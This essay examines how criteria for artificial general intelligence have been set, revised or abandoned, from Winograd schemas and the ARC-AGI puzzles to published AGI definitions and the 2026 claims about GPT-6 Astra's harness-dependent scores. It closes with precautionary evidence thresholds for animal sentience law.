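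The designers had tried to exclude shortcuts. They rejected a pair of questions about a racecar passing a school bus because "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program could answer by counting words. But they never specified which texts to count in, or how subtle a statistical clue had to be before it stopped being "simple". The programs that succeeded had learned from enormous amounts of text, and researchers had then trained them further on questions of the same kind.

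The objections were on record eight years before AI passed the test, so the designers did not invent them afterwards as an excuse. But their case for discounting the result is weaker than it was for chess. Everyone agreed that Deep Blue could do nothing else, whereas people still dispute whether a language model that answers the trophy question correctly has some common sense. The extra training is a less disputed reason to discount the scores, and it would be a reason to discount a student's scores too.

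### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet tried to design a test for which practice would not help. He argued that developers can get a high score at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. Given enough examples, a program that just looks up the most similar situation it has seen could master any video game, but it could barely cope with anything new. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same level, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

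Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees about three examples of an "input" grid and the "output" it turns into, works out the rule and draws the output for a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern. The puzzles require only knowledge that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and can touch, along with counting to about ten and simple geometry. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 secret.

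Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program with human-level scores on his puzzles could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess. He wrote that it might be completely wrong, especially if the puzzles had shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. He also wrote that a good test should not let anyone generate unlimited practice material. These commitments were useful because readers knew in advance what would make a high score less impressive.

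There have been three versions, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

| Version | What it tests | Check on humans | Machines' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a rule from a few examples | One of three high-IQ people solved each puzzle | About 20% in the 2020 contest, 53.5% in 2024, then about 80% for OpenAI's o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules and interpreting symbols | Over 400 untrained people took part | 24% in the 2025 contest; leading models neared human level after about a year |
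| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring games that come with no instructions | At least two of ten people finished each game | Below 1% at release |

The contest scores understate what machines could do because entrants had limited computing power. For years the best contest programs searched blindly through combinations of hand-written steps. Language models did badly until developers gave them time to reason before answering, and o3, which worked this way, did far better than any earlier system.

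The organisers were already preparing the second version, ARC-AGI-2, when OpenAI announced o3's result in December 2024, so o3 did not prompt it. But they released it only in March 2025, after the first version had been beaten, and outsiders could not have checked beforehand what it would require. They handled the third version better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates its preview to July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) then listed the abilities it would test, including exploration, planning and memory, and gave early 2026 as its planned release date.

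The organisers' main complaint about the first two versions is that models can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had anticipated. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that a model can repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own reasoning. After millions of rounds, it has seen puzzles similar to almost everything in the test. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and referred in its reasoning to the correct colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how many points it gained as a result.

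The foundation still credits the models with their earlier success, which it would be unlikely to do if it were merely protecting a conclusion. It says that o3 and its successors have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that ARC-AGI-1 detected this when it first appeared.

In ARC-AGI-3, a machine has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its score for each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who finished that level. The ratio is squared, so a machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A machine that scores below 1% overall may therefore have finished more than 1% of the levels.

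The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an ordinary person might fail many of them. This is a reasonable way to show that the games are solvable, but solving all of them is harder than "easy for humans" suggests.

Before any leading model did well, the foundation also decided to exclude scores obtained with a *harness* from its official results. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. In one game, a harness designed by people who had seen similar games raised a model's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the designers' intelligence.

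### Could ARC's organisers ever run out of tests?

gus1365199 defends the ARC series as fair revision, because each version says what a machine would have to do next. That is true, but the organisers also choose tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. If they keep replacing the ones that machines solve, the newest version will always show machines doing badly. A low score on it shows that a gap remains somewhere, but says little about how large the gap is overall. *ARC-AGI-3* admits that the gap is "definitionally a moving target".

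When Chollet announced o3's result, he gave the process an end point by writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a real criterion, unlike a sceptic's demand for one more test. But he did not say who should look for such tasks or for how long, and with enough effort someone may always find an odd one. The criterion would be more useful with a deadline, for instance if it were met when ten teams had searched for a year without finding such a task.

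He also wrote then that passing ARC-AGI did not amount to AGI, and he did not think o3 had reached AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the organisers give the same warning about ARC-AGI-3. So nobody can accuse them of withdrawing a promise to count a pass as AGI when machines do well, although the name "ARC-AGI" could make readers think they had made one.

Other researchers doubt that the puzzles measure anything so general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1, which is now almost solved, to test whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related problems. This is a good way to detect shortcuts, since a person who had understood the rule should be able to reuse it easily.

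### Bets with written terms

People who bet on AI have to agree beforehand on what will count, which most critics and enthusiasts don't do. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their terms, each of three judges spends two hours with a machine and two hours with each of three people. The machine must fool at least two judges and rank as at least as human as two of the three people. GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations therefore don't settle the bet. Kapor could say so without changing the criteria, because he and Kurzweil wrote them more than twenty years earlier.

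The forecasting website Metaculus has used lists of tests. One of its questions, from 2020, asks when a single "weakly general" system will do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd challenge
- match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions test
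- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

A companion question requires more, including a two-hour Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Three of the four tests on the first list may share a shortcut, since training on enough human text could give a model an advantage in all three.

The most ambitious bet is between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage published its terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

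1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
4. master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
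8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. Both agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. The systems can have some preparation for each task, but they can't be ten separate programs.

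The terms leave a lot to the judges, who will have to decide what is worthy of a Pulitzer. Marcus and Brundage have since made some of the terms more precise. For example, in the last task a system must now convert 20 proofs out of 20, and the proofs may use only mathematics already in the computer libraries or within easy reach of them. This makes the task easier, but it answers a mathematician's objection to the task itself, and both sides accepted the change.

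Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert and four as at the limit of what the best humans can do. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four to win, and almost no human could do that. Success would therefore be impressive, but failure would not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and Marcus and Brundage never said that it would.

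*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction in early 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. An early tally in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

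Some of the tasks may be closer to completion than that suggests. AGI Society reports that within days, OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra, the company's new public model, had put the proof into a form a computer could check. The work is relevant to the ninth and tenth tasks, though one proof falls short of 20 out of 20. The judges have not yet ruled, and the bet has another year to run.

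### Who lowered the bar?

Marcus has also accused the other side of moving the goalposts. In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, defined it as performing better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to set a standard that most humans would not meet. Marcus replied that Legg had lowered the basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Eighteen months earlier, Marcus had proposed a definition that required resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and it had caused no controversy.

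The charge is only partly convincing. "Comparable to human intelligence" doesn't say which humans, and Legg's typical person is one natural reading. Marcus also argues that nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person at arithmetic. That is a good reason to want a more reliable product, but not to deny that a less reliable system is generally intelligent, since people make mistakes in long sums too. Legg also weakens his own complaint by not naming anyone who had raised the standard.

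Dropping physical tasks from definitions of AGI was a clearer case of lowering the criteria. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says common definitions narrowed to mental tasks when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. They later narrowed further, to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

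If people dropped physical tasks only because machines failed them, they moved the goalposts. But Turing had given a better reason in 1950, when he argued that a test of thinking shouldn't penalise a machine for its body, any more than it should penalise a person for losing a race against an aeroplane. Someone who has always agreed with him can leave out physical tasks in good conscience. Marcus and Brundage also left them out, but they said so when they made the bet and gave reasons, including that they didn't want the result to depend on progress in hardware.

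The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the criterion.

| Criterion | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's five-minute game | Passed in 2025 | Turing thought it sufficient, but critics had disagreed since the 1960s |
| Beating anyone at chess | Met in 1997 | Shown to be invalid |
| Winograd schemas | 90% in 2019 | Withdrawn by its own designers, for reasons others had given in advance |
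| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Largely solved by 2026 | Never claimed to be sufficient |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Open until the end of 2027 | Sufficient as strong evidence, by agreement |
| Physical tasks | Not met | Dropped, apparently because machines kept failing |

The last criterion here is the only one that people seem to have abandoned without a good reason, and abandoning it made AGI easier to claim. This doesn't show that sceptics in general change their criteria only for good reasons, because people who write their tests down are probably more careful than most. McCorduck's chorus of critics left no written criteria, so nobody can check whether they changed them.

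## What do current criteria say about the claims of 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within a week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also declared that AGI had arrived. Several criteria for AGI had already been published, but neither man named one that Astra had met.

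### The criteria they could have used

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, Brockman's company, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a system fails if people are still better at half of that work or more. The definition doesn't specify whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. On any reading the standard is very high, since no single person outperforms everyone else at most kinds of paid work. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that the definition may leave out abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. They add that it seems to require someone to deploy the system, so a machine that could do a doctor's job might not count if the law kept it out of hospitals.

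Morris and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, proposed a scale for rating AI systems. A general system is "Emerging" if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks, and "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels are "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). They rated the September 2023 versions of ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, and thought that Competent came closest to what most earlier definitions meant by AGI.

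The Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds because it compares a system with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill each task requires. A system must write English as well as the median fluent writer, and presumably read X-rays as well as the median radiologist. No person could do that across most cognitive tasks. It is also unclear what would count as failure. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system falls short, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. But they also expect that a system could pass without doing every task, because people's abilities are uneven too, and they decline to set a required percentage.

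*A Definition of AGI* (2025) did set one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues complained that AGI had become "a constantly moving goalpost" and defined it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". More than 30 people signed the definition, including Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The definition uses ten kinds of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system is an AGI if it scores 100.

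| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

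Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder. A simple total can hide this gap, since a system with no such memory could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses an average that penalises uneven scores, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%.

The condition for failure is unusually clear, because any score below 100 is a fail. It is also stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests. A well-educated adult who is deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and many others would lose a point or two for speed or working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose not to fix the questions. Instead, anyone may assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions,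 but two assessors could reach different totals.

In March 2026 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They think that existing tests, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, lack robust comparisons with people. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the machine and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then report what share of the sample the machine beats in each of ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. A machine below the median in any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", but the framework sets no pass mark for AGI. Many of the tests didn't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing,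 which were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Shane Legg, who worked on both of the DeepMind frameworks, also has a lower threshold. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he calls an artificial agent *minimal AGI* if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. An agent that couldn't do one of these tasks would not qualify. *Full AGI* would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

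Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, asks for much more. In February 2026 he proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Success would therefore be sufficient, but he did not say what failure would mean. It could hardly show a lack of general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes this complaint about criteria in general. Requiring a machine to do anything that any human can do means requiring the talents of many different geniuses at once, even though it sounds like a demand for ordinary human ability.

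The 1911 test also doesn't work for Astra or any other model trained on texts about relativity. Somebody would have to train a new model only on old texts. There are far fewer of those, so the model might fail simply because it had too little training data.

### What did Brockman and Huang claim?

Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to a New Stack report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

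Brockman came closer to a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the real question was whether a system could learn from you and adapt to your needs, however it stored its memories. He named an ability but didn't say how much of it would be enough. He also said that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. This is his most testable claim, because a pollster could ask people for their thresholds. He didn't claim that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

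Huang made his announcement in a post on X, which Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He also mentioned the Nvidia hardware OpenAI had used to train the model (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). His interest in selling chips is a reason to check the claim, though not to reject it. A bigger problem is that he had already declared the arrival of AGI earlier in the year, when he cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). If AGI had arrived then, it could not arrive again in September, so he probably wasn't using a fixed threshold.

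Since neither man had offered a test, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that others had proposed. Its list goes well beyond those covered so far in this history and includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain; the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a strange kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for.

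The comparison had large gaps. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Robot tests such as the Coffee Test require a body, which Astra doesn't have. The available results were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, so it is evidence of what the company can build but not of how general Astra is.

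### One model, two scores

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that come without instructions, attracted the most attention. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation published a second score of 62.7% on the same day. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, so either of Astra's scores was a huge advance.

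The two scores came from different harnesses. At each step of a game, a model looks at the screen, reasons privately and chooses an action. The foundation's standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts.

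| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores therefore come from different settings. When both scores use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one.

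Judging by the other rows, most of Astra's shortfall was probably due to forgetting, much as language models' errors in long sums were due to how the digits were grouped. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. When the harness kept Astra's reasoning, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A model that couldn't work out the games would have gained much less from keeping its reasoning.

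OpenAI had complained about this five weeks before it released Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff describe their surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did so badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

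A criterion written under the rules of March 2026 would have used Astra's score of 62.7%, not its score with a special harness. The foundation had decided by then to leave scores obtained with such harnesses out of its official results, and it did not announce that it would report both kinds until it published Astra's. Someone who had bet in March that a model would officially reach 90% by September would have lost.

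But the foundation's reason for the rule doesn't fit this case well. It was worried about harnesses whose designers had seen similar games and built in what they knew. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only preserves what the model worked out for itself. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human players could remember what they had worked out on earlier moves. The foundation rightly treats a third harness differently, because it let Astra write and run its own code, which Astra used to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such help, or even a scratch pad.

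Reporting both scores was therefore a legitimate revision. The reason for it was on record before Astra's result and would apply to any company's model, and the foundation kept publishing the old score beside the new one. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the change, but a different harness can also help other companies' models. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with 30.16% before. Their harness may also have helped in ways unrelated to memory, so this is weaker evidence about memory than the foundation's comparison.

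The foundation still believes that "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3" with the standard harness. This is reasonable, since a system that takes good notes doesn't depend on special software. As a requirement for general intelligence, though, it is stricter than anything the human players faced. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, but it suggests that Astra may have done better than an ordinary person even with the harness that suited it less.

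Before launching the test, the foundation predicted that machines would still need more actions than people, even in games the machines could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation reported that its prediction had failed and called the result a "material milestone".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* claims that OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". If so, OpenAI relied on a test whose organisers said at its launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The choice between 62.7% and 99.9% matters a good deal for comparing models, but much less for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

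### The case that general intelligence is already here

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic in many languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that this breadth isn't enough if a system can't do mathematics reliably. Their objection was good when GPT-4 earned 4 points out of 10 for mathematics, but it is weak now that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved a famous open problem and Astra gets nearly everything right on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

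ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a machine can work out unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra learned to play them in fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded, which is evidence against another claim sceptics used to make, that models could only repeat what was in their training data.

The models still have gaps, but so do people. Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories. Like GPT-5, they would score about zero for storing memories on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, yet we still consider them generally intelligent. They rely on what they learned earlier in life, much as a model relies on its training. A sceptic who treats the same gap as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence is applying different criteria to people and machines, a mistake like the one Buckner found in research on animals.

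This is a strong argument against criteria that demand perfection or genius, but it is less convincing as an argument that the remaining gaps don't matter.

### The case that it is not

A sceptic can accept all of those achievements and still point out that general intelligence lets people take on unfamiliar work and finish it. A person who can't form new memories needs a lot of help to do that, and Astra needed help too. At the maximum setting, it scored 36 points lower when it had to rely on its own notes than when software preserved its reasoning. A defender can reply that the software is part of the system, and Burnell and colleagues do recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools. But they admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

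Success at games also doesn't guarantee success at work. ARC Prize warns that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Astra scored below 75% on OSWorld 2.0, which is closer to office work, but that score is hard to judge without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. When Astra came out, Fried wrote that it was not yet clear how well it could do advanced work in practice without making critical errors.

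In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more theoretical argument. He divides discovery into finding patterns in data, deducing what follows from given assumptions, and inventing a new explanation. He thinks that AI has mastered the first and is rapidly mastering the second, but has no mechanism for the third. His example of the third is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little data to suggest it. The paper dates from January 2026, before that year's biggest successes in mathematics, but those successes neither refute nor support his view, because proving an existing conjecture is mostly deduction. If machines can't do what Einstein did, they share that limit with almost all people.

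Sceptics therefore do better to ask about ordinary competence than about genius. The people who announced AGI also never showed that Astra met any of the published criteria. The table gives the evidence on each criterion.

| Criterion | What would count as failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | People are still better at half of all paid work or more | None offered by Brockman or Huang |
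| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" (2023) | Too many tasks done worse than the median skilled adult | No agreed list of tasks or number of failures |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score (2025) | Anything below 100 | 57 for GPT-5; the definition's website had nothing newer in August 2026 |
| Legg's minimal AGI | A mental task that most people can do and the machine can't | Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but that is only one kind of task |
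| Hassabis's 1911 test (2026) | Not stated | Can't be run on models that have read about relativity |

The claim that AGI has arrived is most plausible if AGI means doing most of the mental tasks a typical person can do, one at a time, and least plausible if it means doing skilled work across the economy without help. Someone could hold both views and would then agree with each side about half the time.

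### Should people stop using the term?

Some observers took the events of September 2026 as a reason to give up on the term "AGI". Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating it as what it had become, a marketing term. Anyone with something to sell can say that AGI has arrived, and nobody can prove them wrong, because they haven't said what they mean. A plain description would often be more useful too. "Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people" and "Astra does worse when it has to rely on its own notes" are both informative, and they don't conflict. Calling Astra an AGI would add no information to these descriptions, and people would argue about the word.

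Researchers at Google DeepMind have partly moved away from a single threshold for AGI. Morris and colleagues replaced it with levels, and Burnell and colleagues replaced the levels with a profile of abilities, although both papers kept "AGI" in their titles.

Many researchers and executives have predicted when AGI will arrive, and others have predicted that current methods will never produce it. If everyone drops the term now, just as some of those predictions come due, nobody will have to admit they were wrong.

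The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague boundary matters more the closer one gets to it. A traveller in Berlin can say that she isn't in Paris without knowing where Paris ends, but in the suburbs she needs a map to tell. In 2019 hardly anyone had to choose between definitions of AGI, because every machine failed all of them by a wide margin. Once machines meet some definitions but not others, two people who have used the term in the same way for years can look at the same test results and disagree about whether AGI exists.

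Irving's point is a reason to use the word "AGI" more exactly, which doesn't require abolishing it or agreeing on a single meaning. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived can name the definition, the model, the test and the harness. Brockman could have said whether he thought Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter, and other people could then have checked.

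## What happens when law, money or safety depends on a criterion?

Very little depended on whether Brockman was right about the AGI era, but a year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights to the company's technology. People also use criteria for mental abilities to decide which animals the law should protect, and criteria for dangerous abilities to decide which AI models a company may release. They usually have to act before the evidence is conclusive, so they need to decide how much evidence is enough.

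That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an animal can feel pain, *C* the cost of protecting it if it can't, and *H* the harm of leaving it unprotected if it can. Protection has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the evidence puts the probability that crabs feel pain at 0.3, and a government is considering two laws. The costs here are invented.

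| Law | Cost if crabs can't feel pain | Harm of not acting if they can | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks must stun crabs before boiling them | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Nobody may fish for crabs | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

The same evidence justifies the stunning law but not the ban. An official can support one and oppose the other without changing the criterion for pain, because a law's drawbacks affect only how probable pain must be to justify it. But an official who put the probability of pain at 0.3 when discussing stunning and at 0.01 when discussing the ban would be letting those drawbacks influence the estimate itself.

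### One sign of pain, or eight?

*Sentience* is the capacity to have feelings such as pain. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a deliberately low threshold for it in animal welfare law. Under his rule, if experiments of normal scientific quality find statistically significant evidence of one credible indicator of sentience in one species, lawmakers should aim to protect the entire order it belongs to. An order is a group of related species, such as the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch accepted that people who always want to weigh expected costs against expected benefits would reject this sort of precaution. But they could still support protection, since weighing costs and benefits can favour it even when the probability of sentience is low, as it did for stunning crabs.

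Woodruff (2017) thought the rule required too little evidence, because an indicator found in one experiment may not appear in a slightly different one. He cited Barry Magee and Robert Elwood, who gave shore crabs a choice of two dark shelters, with electric shocks in one. The crabs learned to choose the other. When Magee and Elwood later presented the shelters one at a time, the crabs didn't learn which to avoid, although they became quicker to leave the one with the shocks. Woodruff also warned that the same evidence can fit several theories. Statistical significance doesn't show which theory is right, since Clever Hans's answers were significant too.

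Brown (2017) made the opposite complaint in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific*. She argued that Birch's rule offers an animal no protection when several weak lines of evidence point towards sentience but none is statistically significant by itself. A simple calculation supports her. Suppose the probability of sentience starts at 0.2, and each line of evidence is twice as likely to appear if the animal is sentient as if it is not. One line raises the probability to 0.33, and four raise it to 0.8 if they are independent. Four experiments from one laboratory may not be independent.

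Both objections are good, because the rule counts indicators without weighing them. In his reply, *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch conceded that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection. That is sensible, since research usually costs less than a law and so needs less evidence to justify it. He would also let lawmakers extend protection to related orders. *Shoring up the precautionary BAR* (2017) went further and proposed requiring one more indicator.

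Birch soon had to apply such ideas to a real decision. As he recounts in LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023), the UK government asked him and his colleagues in 2020 to assess decapods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Officials wanted to know whether welfare law should cover them. The team's 2021 review used eight criteria:

1. The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
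2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents change its response to harm.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against getting a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by guarding or rubbing a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with other events, beyond just getting used to it or becoming more sensitive.
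8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

The team graded its confidence for each criterion according to the quality and reliability of the evidence. Only criteria with "high" or "very high" confidence counted towards the total. Seven or eight criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, and three or four as substantial evidence. The table combines results from the review with later assessments that used the same criteria.

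| Animals | Criteria met | Description of the evidence | Covered by the UK's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong | Yes |
| Adult flies and cockroaches | 6 | Strong | No |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong | Yes |
| Squid | 5 | Substantial | Yes |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial | Yes |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown | Yes |

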